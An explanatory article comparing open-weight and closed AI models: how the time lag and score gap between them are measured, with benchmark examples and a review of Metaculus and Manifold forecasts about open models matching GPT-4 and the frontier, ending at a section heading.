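# How Far Open-Weight AI Models Trail Closed Ones: Forecasts and Measurements

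## What the lag is and how it is calculated

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface. It is open-weight if the developer publishes the weights, which lets anyone with enough computing power download the model, run it privately and alter it. Most of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are closed, while Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight.

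"Open-weight" is a looser term than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for the "open source" label, wants developers to share the training data and code as well, TIME reported in November 2024. Meta does not do so for Llama, and disputes the definition. For measuring the lag, a model counts as open-weight if people can download its weights, regardless of its licence or whether its data and code are shared.

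The most capable models have usually been closed, and the lag is the time open-weight models take to reach the same level. Since 2023, forecasters have tried to predict the lag and several groups have tried to measure it. Their estimates range from a few months to about a year and a half.

Governments care about the lag because nobody can take published weights back. In February 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, asked the public in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* whether anyone could estimate the time between a closed model and an open one of similar performance, and how that time would change. Withers (2024) explains in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the think tank CNAS, that the company behind a closed model can filter requests,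 watch for misuse and cut users off. Users who download a model's weights can generally remove such safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats the lag as "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Defenders who can use the best closed systems have that long to fix their networks before attackers may get similar abilities without the safeguards. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that if the lag grows, regulators can concentrate on closed models, where dangerous abilities will show up first and where there is a company to regulate. If it shrinks, she said, they have to think much harder about open models.

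The replies to the US government disagreed widely. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published that July, collects several of them. The Center for AI Policy used benchmark scores to estimate a lag of about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI used human ratings of the models and suggested six months to a year. Stability AI said that one open model rivalled the closed model GPT-3.5 after about eight months and another exceeded it after about ten. Meta answered that no general estimate was possible. By November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the lag at less than a year. Much of the disagreement arises because people compare different things and have different standards for what counts as a match.

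### Lag and score gap

Nearly all measurements start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred competition mathematics problems scored by the percentage a model gets right. The frontier on a benchmark is the best score any released model has reached by a given date. Closed and open-weight models each have their own frontier, and there are two ways to compare them.

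The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given date. The two do not always rise and fall together. In the invented example below, the lag is counted from the month when a closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model does now.

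| Date | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 40 | 34 | 6 points | unknown |
| January, year 2 | 46 | 40 | 6 points | 12 months |
| July, year 2 | 56 | 46 | 10 points | 6 months |
| July, year 3 | 56 | 55 | 1 point | 12 months |

Between January and July of year 2, the lag halves from twelve months to six, but the score gap grows from 6 points to 10. The best closed models are now improving faster, so each month of lag corresponds to more points. Over the following year, closed models do not improve, and open-weight models come within one point of them. The lag still doubles to twelve months, because open-weight models have only just passed a level that closed models passed twelve months earlier.

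Something like this speeding-up has happened. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the frontier has since climbed 14 points a year on its index of many benchmarks, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A six-month lag means a gap of 7 points at the faster pace and 3 at the slower one.

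The score gap is more useful for choosing a model to work with today, and the lag is more useful for estimating how long a dangerous ability will stay behind a company's safeguards. Months also mean the same thing on every test, whereas a five-point gap on an easy benchmark may not be comparable to a five-point gap on a hard one.

### A worked example: o1-preview and DeepSeek R1

*How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks by the team that runs the coding test WeirdML, measures the lag as the time between a closed model first crossing a given score and an open-weight model crossing the same score. The study illustrates this method with two reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days (about 4.3 months) later.

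The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to determine whether R1 really matched o1-preview. The scores below come from two entries in Epoch AI's database of models, *o1-preview* and *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*. The second entry also lists the January version of R1, which is the version shown here.

| Test | o1-preview | R1 (January 2025) | Level matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 82% | 93% | yes |
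| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 31% | 53% | yes |
| METR time horizon (length of task a model completes half the time) | 20 minutes | 27 minutes | yes |
| SimpleBench (conceptual reasoning) | 42% | 31% | no |
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) | 48% | 36% | no |

R1 had gone well past o1-preview in mathematics, and 4.3 months is a fair figure for the lag there. On SimpleBench and WeirdML, open-weight models had not yet caught up, so the lag was still growing. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025, released more than eight months after o1-preview, still fell short of it with 41% on SimpleBench and 42% on WeirdML. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open-weight model had matched the o1 advance on WeirdML eleven months after o1-preview came out.

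The starting date is also debatable. DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", meaning the full o1 rather than o1-preview. VentureBeat reported that the comparison was with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, which would make the lag 34 days. The end date is firm. DeepSeek had earlier put a preview of R1 on the web, and *Reasoning Revealed* described it as comparable to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests, but this preview does not count when calculating the lag because DeepSeek had not published the weights.

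The same open-weight model can therefore have a lag of about one month, about four months or more than eleven months, and each figure is defensible.

### Looking forward and looking back

The 4.3-month lag can be assigned to either September 2024 or January 2025, depending on how lag is defined. The forward-looking lag is the time from a closed model's release until an open-weight model matches it, so the 4.3 months belong to September, when o1-preview came out. The backward-looking lag is how long ago closed models were at the level of the current best open-weight model, so the 4.3 months belong to January, when an open-weight model matched o1-preview. Once a closed model has been matched, both definitions give the same number for that pair.

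The forward-looking lag of today's best closed model cannot be known yet, because no open-weight model has matched it. The lag is at least as long as the time since that model's release. A statement such as "open models are six months behind" is almost always backward-looking. It describes how long open-weight models took to match an earlier closed model, and it applies to the newest closed models only if open-weight developers keep catching up at the same speed.

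AISI ran into this limit in the summer of 2026. That April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. AISI could calculate how many months behind the best open-weight models were, but not when they would reach the level of those two models. It warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps.

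Backward-looking lag figures grow even when no new model is released. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed model that came out four months earlier. If no better open-weight model appears in the next two months, the lag grows to six months. It falls again when a better one is released. Developers and journalists tend to compare models on release day, when the lag is at its lowest, so an average over many days is less misleading.

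An open-weight model can also jump several levels at once, some that closed models passed long ago and some that they passed only recently. A count by levels then records several lags for one release, and the longest can exceed the model's lag behind the closed models nearest to it in score. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* asked how the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could be shown as ten months behind when the earliest closed model the reader listed as beating it was from July 2025. The reply was that its release ended a wait of about ten months, which the count has to include.

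### Levels not yet matched, models not yet released

Averaging only the completed waits tends to understate the lag, because longer waits are more likely to be unfinished when the average is calculated. Suppose closed models pass four new levels in one year, in January, April, July and October, and open-weight models will need 4, 12, 4 and 12 months to match them. The true average is 8 months. An analyst who calculates the average at the end of December finds only two completed waits, for the January and July levels, and reports 4 months.

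In a forward-looking chart, the error is largest for the most recent dates. A level that closed models first reached two months ago can appear only if an open-weight model matched it within two months, so the lag seems to shrink towards the present even if it isn't shrinking. One remedy is to keep unmatched levels in the data with a minimum lag ("eleven months so far"), as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. *How far behind are open models?* instead looks backward and dates each lag by the release of the open-weight model that ended it, which doesn't bias recent lags towards being short.

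This second remedy works well while progress is steady and less well after a sudden advance. In September 2024 closed models moved well ahead on many tests at once. By January R1 had matched them on the mathematics tests, and those lags were recorded as 4.3 months. Open-weight models took longer to catch up on SimpleBench and WeirdML, and those lags were recorded only once they had ended, as long lags dated to later models. A low point in early 2025 followed by a rise is therefore partly what we would expect if open-weight developers reproduced the easier part of a single advance first.

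Unreleased models are a separate problem, and better statistics cannot solve it. Every public measurement compares released models, and closed developers do not release everything they have. Epoch AI notes that they hold back some of their most capable models for reasons of safety, commerce or competition, and names this as a reason why its own estimate may be too low. The worked example contains a case. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of 12 September, the company reported results for o1 itself and released only "an early version" of it. OpenAI's ability was therefore already ahead of what outsiders could test, and the time from that ability to a downloadable equivalent was longer than any count from release dates can show. In this sense every public figure is a lower bound: it gives the distance to what closed developers sell, and the distance to what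 they have built can only be equal or greater. (Mistakes in testing can still push a published figure too high.)

Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, as the web preview of R1 shows. That does not cancel the effect, because what matters is when the public can download a model with a given ability, and a model available only on DeepSeek's servers cannot be downloaded either.

### How a forecasting question works

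Forecasting requires making all these choices in advance. Each question on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. For a question about open-weight models, the criteria must specify which models count as open, which test they must pass and by what date, and whose results are valid. Participants enter probabilities, or a range of dates if the question asks when something will happen. The site combines their entries into a community prediction, typically a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

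Manifold, another site, runs markets in play money. In a simple market, a share in "yes" pays 100 units if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 implies a probability of about 30%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 50% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. When few people trade, one or two of them can move the price a long way.

Both kinds of forecast are only as informative as the rule used to resolve them. Suppose forecasters were asked in September 2024 whether an open-weight model would match o1-preview by the end of January 2025. The answer is yes if the test is MATH Level 5, but no if the test is SimpleBench and R1 is the best open-weight candidate. A forecaster who predicted R1 perfectly, including its scores, could still have answered incorrectly by misreading the criteria.

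## Forecasts that an open model would match GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its weights private. That year, people on two forecasting sites began predicting when an equally good model would be available to download. Their target was fixed, which made the task easier than predicting when open-weight models would reach the frontier. The two targets were the same at first, because GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale of model ability, for roughly a year. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Once other closed models had passed GPT-4, an open-weight developer could match it and still be well behind the frontier.

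Open-weight developers were almost certain to match a fixed level of performance like GPT-4's eventually, so these forecasts are interesting mainly for the predicted dates. By most measures, Meta matched GPT-4 in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1 405B.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* had a deadline at the end of 2026 and drew 63 forecasters. Another Metaculus question, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), opened on 28 September 2023 and drew 107 forecasters. It would resolve yes if a model as capable as the original GPT-4 was "widely available for download" before 1 January 2025. Both questions resolved yes.

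The tighter question avoids two disputes that later arose on Manifold. It specifies the original GPT-4, which matters because OpenAI released several later versions. It also depends only on whether people can download the model, so licences and training data don't matter. Resolving it still requires judging whether the open model is "at least as capable".

Metaculus displays a final community prediction of 99% for both questions. This is very weak evidence of foresight, because the tighter question stayed open until 31 December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B came out, and by then forecasters could look at the test results.

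The community's Metaculus score on the end-of-2026 question is more informative. This "baseline score" compares a forecast with a coin flip. If the event happens, a constant forecast of probability *p* scores 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), so 50% scores 0 and 100% scores 100. The community scored 22.0, the same as a constant forecast of about 58%.

That is only an average, and a community that spent half the time at 36% and half at 95% would have scored almost the same. The typical forecast may also have been higher than 58%, because scores can be reduced for unused time when a question resolves long before its deadline. Still, the score suggests that forecasters leaned towards yes for much of the period but weren't sure, even though the deadline was almost four years after GPT-4's release.

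### What counted as a match on Manifold

Manifold lets any user write a market, and its users wrote several about GPT-4 with very different rules.

The simplest forecast question was Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of school and university subjects. GPT-4 had the highest score, 86.4%, so an open model had to average at least that. A trader objected that this had technically happened already, through "clear data contamination", and pointed to an article about beating GPT-4 with a model of only 13 billion weights. Contamination means that a model has seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. A model far below GPT-4 in general ability can therefore meet a criterion based on one public score.

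Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* used the average of three tests, which is harder to pass by accident than a single test. The tests were MMLU; HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible continuation of a short passage; and ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Test | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 95.3% | not reported |
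| MMLU | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| ARC | 96.3% | 96.9% |

Meta had not reported a HellaSwag score, probably because of contamination. The market's creator still resolved it yes on 3 January 2025, citing the other two scores and Llama's higher rating on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models.

That judgment was probably right. GPT-4's three scores add up to 278.0, so Llama needed more than 92.5% on HellaSwag for a higher average, almost three points below GPT-4's own score there. The comparison was not quite fair, though. GPT-4 was given a few worked examples before each question. Llama was given none, but on MMLU it could reason step by step before answering, which usually helps, and it led on that test by only 2.2 points.

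Manifold's market *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4* relied on AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. An open model had to come within 1% of GPT-4's win rate under any one of the available judges. These judges respond to an answer's style as well as its correctness, and allowing any of them gave an open model several chances to qualify. One trader thought that Nvidia's Nemotron had already settled the market, "assuming this means original GPT-4". Others asked which GPT-4 the market referred to, and whether GPT-4o, the May 2024 version, counted.

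Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released with a better performance* had the loosest rule. A model had to match or beat GPT-4 on at least three benchmarks that were "reasonably standard at the time" and fairly general. The benchmarks were sensibly left unnamed because researchers keep changing their minds about which tests are good. But there are many standard benchmarks, and a model somewhat weaker than GPT-4 overall could well match it on three of them.

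Traders also argued about what counted as "open". The creator of the MMLU market counted any model whose weights people outside the company could get, even if hackers had stolen and posted them online, because the market was meant to track the potential for misuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for AI forecasts, replied that this made the market practically the same as Kokotajlo's own, which asked whether a GPT-4-level model would be available for download by the end of 2024.

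Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, by contrast, required a "codebase freely available to the public". It had 73 traders, more than three times as many as the market on Meta. To qualify, a model had to beat GPT-4-1106, the November 2023 version, on "at least X" major benchmarks. The creator planned to specify X later but never did. After Llama 3.1 came out, traders disagreed about whether it qualified, and the creator had stopped replying. One trader wrote that the answer was almost certainly yes if Llama counted as open source, another thought that Llama clearly failed the codebase condition, and a third asked what the codebase of a language model even was.

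The market eventually resolved "N/A", which cancels the bets. Its price in late 2024 is a poor guide to what traders thought of open-weight models, because they were also betting on how a moderator would interpret the rules.

### Which GPT-4

The choice of GPT-4 version matters because OpenAI kept improving the model under the same name. Epoch AI has published scores for three versions and for small open-weight models that run on a single high-end gaming graphics card. The table shows when the first of these small models passed each version on two tests, GPQA Diamond (very hard multiple-choice science questions) and Arena (the voting leaderboard mentioned above).

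| Version of GPT-4 | Passed on GPQA Diamond | Passed on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | April 2024: Phi-3 Medium, 33% against 31% | June 2024: Gemma 2 27B, 1,286 against 1,275 |
| November 2023 | September 2024: Qwen2.5 32B, 47% against 42% | March 2025: QwQ-32B, 1,336 against 1,314 |
| May 2024 (GPT-4o) | November 2024: QwQ-32B-Preview, 56% against 49% | March 2025: Gemma 3 27B, 1,363 against 1,343 |

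A prediction market on whether a model of this size would match GPT-4 by the end of 2024 would have resolved yes on GPQA for all three versions of GPT-4. On Arena, it would have resolved yes for the June 2023 version and no for the two later ones. Larger open-weight models may have passed some of these levels sooner, so open-weight models in general passed them no later than the dates given.

Some of these wins are narrow. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so Phi-3 Medium's lead over GPT-4 is about four questions, which could easily be luck. The same model scored more than 70 points below GPT-4 on Arena. Epoch also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so these models may lag further behind in real use than their scores imply.

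### Epoch's sixteen months

A November 2024 report by Epoch AI found that Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, according to TIME. This is the time between GPT-4's release in mid-March 2023 and Llama 3.1 405B's release on 23 July 2024. Ben Cottier, the lead researcher, estimated that the best open models in general trailed closed ones by about one year.

Epoch's researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the top open and closed models on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and found that open models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. The shortest and longest lags come from particular tests and may concern other pairs of models, so they don't show when an open model matched GPT-4. But the range is wide enough to change how the forecasts look. Five months after GPT-4's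 release is August 2023, before the tighter Metaculus question opened, and 22 months after is January 2025, just past its deadline.

The researchers also compared training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Compute has historically been a good guide to ability, and it doesn't depend on the choice of test questions. But training methods improve, so a developer who starts later can often reach the same ability with less compute. Open-weight models may therefore catch up in ability before they catch up in compute, so a lag measured in compute can be longer than the lag in ability.

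Other measurements mostly point to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the first open-weight model to match GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on the coding test WeirdML, too, open-weight models took more than a year to equal GPT-4, and Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so. Epoch AI's database entry *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second among the 67 models Epoch tracked at the time of its release. Its ECI score of 128 equals that of GPT-4o, then two months old, and is well above that of the original GPT-4 from March 2023.

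*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives a less flattering result. It combined four benchmarks from the period into one score, scaling each so that the best result was 100. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V3 was the first open-weight model to match it, with 94.1 in December 2024. On this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was also the first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 75.7, although Stability AI had told the US government that an open model exceeded GPT-3.5 after about ten months.

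The original GPT-4's place on that scale is uncertain. Cloutier and colleagues argue that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, and that the frontier rose little beyond GPT-4 in those years. If so, GPT-4 would have scored not far below 95, Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen short, and open models may not have matched GPT-4 until DeepSeek V3, 21 months after GPT-4. Even then, the match would have come before the end of 2024. The answer to the tighter Metaculus question therefore seems safe under any of these measurements, though the date of the match could be off by about five months.

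### What Epoch expected of Llama 4

According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, Epoch also expected in its report that the gap would close rapidly. TIME's article connected this with Llama 4, the next generation of Meta's models, which could shrink the gap further if Meta released it openly. This was a natural view in November 2024 because the open models that people compared with the best closed ones had almost always been Llamas, as the newsletter Interconnects recalls.

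The gap did narrow, but Meta contributed little to that. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before Meta released Llama 4 in April. Llama 4 had open weights, as predicted, but *Beyond the Binary* says it performed worse than expected, and Cloutier and colleagues blame its Maverick version for ending the momentum that R1 had given open models. In the year to early 2026, the open models that attracted the kind of attention R1 had all came from China.

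The forecast correctly predicted the direction of the change but named the wrong company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the gap had narrowed since January 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its later estimates of the gap, about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch had changed its method by then, which may explain part of the drop from a year.

### Early, late or about right?

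Manifold's lists of related markets preserve some undated prices from before the outcome was clear. In one list, traders gave a 12% chance that an open-source model as good as GPT-4 would exist by June 2024 and, in the AlpacaEval market, an 83% chance that one would match it by the end of that year. In a third market, which offered a choice of periods and used the three-benchmark rule, traders gave the second half of 2024 an 88% chance.

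The prices of 12% and 83% imply a chance of about 71% that the match would come between July and December, and Llama 3.1 405B was released on 23 July. The forecasts look excellent, but how impressive they are depends on when traders set the prices. The list probably dates from the first half of 2024, when the match was at most some months away. Traders would be unlikely to leave a June 2024 market at 12% long after June. They also gave only an 82% chance that Llama 4 would be openly released and as good as GPT-4, which would be oddly low once Llama 3.1 405B was out.

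By then there were strong hints that an open model would match GPT-4. While Llama 3 was still in training, a trader in the market on Meta posted news that the company planned to have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, by the end of the year. Because Meta produced nearly all the leading open models, the forecast depended largely on whether it would finish a large model and publish it.

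The prices also deserve less weight because trading was thin and the rules differed. The market with a choice of periods seems to have had seven traders, and it put the chance for the first half of 2024 at only 2%, against 12% in the June market. The rules explain some of that difference, because one market required a model "as good as" GPT-4 and the other had "better" in its title. The deadline "by June" was also ambiguous. Gemma 2 27B passed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on Arena on 24 June 2024, which is in time if the deadline was the end of June but too late if it was the beginning.

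Traders did worse on small models. In the same list, they gave 13% to an open model with fewer than 20 billion weights beating GPT-4 on most language benchmarks by the end of 2024, and 35% to a model as capable as GPT-4 running on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, by March 2025. In December 2024 Microsoft released phi-4, which has about 15 billion weights. It scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but was slightly behind on Arena, with 1,258 against 1,275. Gemma 2 27B, which Epoch counts among the models that fit on one high-end gaming card, had beaten that version of GPT-4 on both tests six months earlier. Both probabilities therefore look too low, although two tests are too few to show which model was better on most benchmarks, and the 4090 has less memory than the newest cards. Traders seem to have foreseen that Meta would match GPT-4 with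 an enormous model, but underestimated how quickly other developers would get similar results from models a small fraction of that size.

There is much less evidence about the 2023 forecasts. The Metaculus community's average was equivalent to 58% on a question with a deadline at the end of 2026. This suggests that the community was too cautious, because an open model matched GPT-4 about 29 months before the deadline. If the early resolution lowered the score, the community was less cautious than this average suggests. Forecasters seem to have been about right by the first half of 2024 and, if anything, to have expected the match too late before then.

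## Forecasts that an open model would reach the frontier itself

The frontier advances as new models are released, whereas GPT-4 is a fixed target. By Cloutier and colleagues' scoring, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, but o1-preview had already been out for three months.

Open-weight models that trail by a steady six months will never reach the frontier, because reaching it requires cutting the lag to zero, at least for a while. A forecast about reaching the frontier should therefore be more informative about the lag than a forecast about matching GPT-4. But a forecasting question has to define "frontier" and how close is close enough, and the answers to several of these questions depended more on those definitions than on the models.

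In *AI safety forecasting questions*, Sempere (2023) drew up a long list of questions for the funder Open Philanthropy. One asked how long it would take, after the first AI able to automate 65% of current work, for an equally capable free, open-source model to appear. Sempere gave this question the highest rating for importance but also tagged it as one that might be impossible to resolve. Two questions about when an open model would match GPT-4's benchmark scores got lower ratings and no such tag. Sempere suggested that a "resolution council", a panel using its own judgment, could settle hard questions.

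### A frontier model on 1 January

On 10 October 2023, Metaculus users RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked about four dates in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, which eventually drew 126 forecasters. The question belonged to a series for the Effective Institutions Project, a research group that wanted forecasts about powerful institutions to help people make better strategic decisions (Metaculus, *Effective Institutions Project*, 2023).

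| 1 January of | Community prediction, December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | already resolved | no |
| 2025 | 15% | yes |
| 2026 | 25% | annulled |
| 2028 | 30% | still to come |

The first result was easy to predict. The community's baseline score was 91.8, the same as a constant forecast of about 94% on "no" would have earned.

The 15% forecast for 2025 looks badly wrong, especially because it was made so late. Metaculus displayed it beside an invitation to make forecasts for 2025 before 1 January, which dates it to December 2024, when forecasters had at most a few weeks left to forecast. A constant 15% forecast scores about −174 if the event happens, while a 50% forecast scores 0. In a smaller conditional question, 18 Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance to what seems to be the same event.

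So late in the year, though, little about AI was left to predict. Llama 3.1 405B had been out for five months, and DeepSeek V3, released in the last week of December, was the only important open-weight model still to come. Most of the remaining uncertainty must have been about what "frontier" meant. If it meant the best model in the world, 15% was too high. According to Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab will have* (2024), OpenAI had the top MMLU score on that day. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) shows a large gap on that science test, with o1 at 73% and DeepSeek V3 at 55%.

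The "yes" makes sense only under a looser standard, such as being in the same class as GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 met that standard, and Llama 3.1 405B arguably did too. By that standard, an open-weight model can count as "frontier" while several months behind, so the result does not show that the lag had reached zero.

Metaculus annulled the 2026 part before the question's date of 1 January 2026, apparently on 21 October 2025, so the annulment doesn't show which models were best on that date. Annulling a question cancels its scores, so nobody can grade the 25% forecast. Of the three dates that have passed, one gave an easy "no", one gave a "yes" that depends on a definition, and the annulled one gave no result.

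A stricter definition of the frontier would include models that companies have built but not released. The Manifold market *The gap will close between the quality of open source language models* used Google's internal models as the frontier, and traders at one point gave a 29% chance that the gap would close within two years. Outsiders cannot test internal models, so the market's creator planned to resolve it by personal opinion and admitted to having no better idea.

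### Seven points on GPQA Diamond

Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* resolves yes if, at the end of 2026, the best open-weight model scores at most 7.0 points below the best model of any kind. Models get no worked examples but may reason step by step.

When the market opened in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 59.4% and Llama 3.1 405B had 51.1%, a gap of 8.3 points. A trader later reported a gap of 4.2 points. In mid-2025 the reported gap was 11.1 points, between xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. The price on Manifold moved much less than the gap, from 52% in September 2024 to 60% in July 2025 and 49% after the 11.1-point reading.

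That reading is uncertain. Vals AI lists the same two models at 88.1% and 71.5%, a gap of almost 17 points, and the market's rule does not specify whose test results count. Kimi K2 may also have been the wrong model to compare. It did not reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025, which did, was probably better at this kind of question.

The larger problem is saturation. As the best models approach 100%, their scores bunch together, so the gap in scores shrinks even if open-weight models stay just as far behind in time. The table illustrates this with the best closed-model scores in Vals AI's results at half-year intervals, on the assumption that open-weight models always trail by exactly six months.

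| Mid-month | Best closed model | Score | Open-weight score at a six-month lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.3% | | |
| January 2025 | o1 | 73.2% | 59.3% | 13.9 points |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 88.1% | 73.2% | 14.9 points |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 88.1% | 3.5 points |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 91.7% | 3.8 points |

On these figures, the market would have resolved no at any time up to mid-2025 and yes at the start of 2026, even though the lag had not changed.

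Something similar happened to the real scores. By September 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had scored 92.9%, or 184 of the test's 198 questions. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had 189. The gap was only five questions, or 2.5 points, but Google had released its model in February, about five months before Kimi K3. On Epoch AI's combined index, where top models are not close to a maximum score, neither the lag nor the score gap shrank. The score gap averaged 7 points in Epoch's 2025 estimate and 8 points in the first part of 2026.

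The market is open until the end of December 2026, but it seems very unlikely to resolve no. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, less than 4 points above Kimi K3's score on Vals AI's run. A closed model would have to answer all 198 questions correctly to beat Kimi K3's 184 by more than 7 percentage points, and its lead would then be only 7.07 points.

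A trader had anticipated this problem, writing that the market would almost always resolve yes if GPQA saturated by 2026 and that an average over the leading benchmarks might be better. The creator replied that "leading benchmark" was too ambiguous and that they had wanted something concrete. Both concerns were reasonable, since a named test can saturate before the deadline and an unspecified one can lead to the kind of disputes that ruined some of the GPT-4 markets. Vals AI has since stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because the scores no longer separate them.

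RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, found that open and closed models had also largely solved HumanEval, an older test made up of short programming problems. IBM's Granite 4.1, with 30 billion weights, matched the score of Llama 3.1 405B from two years earlier. A forecasting question that used HumanEval to measure the gap would by now have resolved "yes", but that result would be almost no evidence of how open-weight models compare with closed ones.

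### LeCun's "unbeatable"

On 14 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that open-source models "will soon become unbeatable". The Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* set a deadline of the end of 2025 for this to come true. It drew 403 traders, compared with eight for the GPQA market.

The judge was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about advanced AI. A "yes" required open-source models to be "decisively" more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. To show this, either open models would have to fill all the leaderboards, with the successors of GPT-4 and Claude far behind, or most business spending on inference (running trained models) would have to go to models built on open ones. If there was any doubt, the answer would be "no". Licences did not matter much, and models such as Llama would count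 as open.

Traders on Manifold gave LeCun a 12% chance of being right in September 2024 and a 1.4% chance in late October 2025. The market resolved no on 1 January 2026.

Some traders thought lower cost should have been enough. Early in 2025, one argued that R1 was indisputably the best model considering both price and ability. Near the end of the year, another called a market price of 1% "kinda wild", given that the rule mentioned cost-efficiency. Around the same time, a commenter wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking equalled the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost.

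Others answered that the rule counted cost-efficiency only if it showed up in spending. The trader who had argued for R1 conceded this, but complained that the market would resolve no even if LeCun was right in spirit. The complaint is partly fair, because spending depends on trust, convenience and politics as well as on value for money. One trader compared paying for a closed model to buying bottled water, arguing that a business that earns ten times what a model costs can easily pay double for reliability. Yudkowsky would also have had to estimate total spending on inference, because nobody publishes it.

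Still, LeCun's word was "unbeatable", and a cheap model that is less capable than an expensive one has been beaten on ability, so the "no" looks right. That resolution is very weak evidence of the size of the lag, because the market would have resolved the same way if open-weight models had been a month behind, a year behind, or even slightly ahead.

### More compute than GPT-4

Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* asked when the public would be able to download models trained with various power-of-ten multiples of GPT-4's compute. In January 2025 it had seven forecasters. Their median date for one of these multiples was August 2027, and they put half of the probability between August 2026 and November 2028.

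With so few forecasters the date itself deserves little weight. Epoch AI's estimate for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 also shows how far compute and ability can separate. The usual approximation multiplies the number of weights the model uses at each step by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six:

6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twenty times that of DeepSeek-V2. Yet DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, against 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. An open-weight developer could therefore overtake GPT-4 on a hard test years before the Metaculus question recorded anything. The question tracks how much computing power developers are willing to use on a model that they then give away. That matters for judging whether open-weight developers can keep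 up, but it doesn't measure how far they trail.

### First place on a leaderboard

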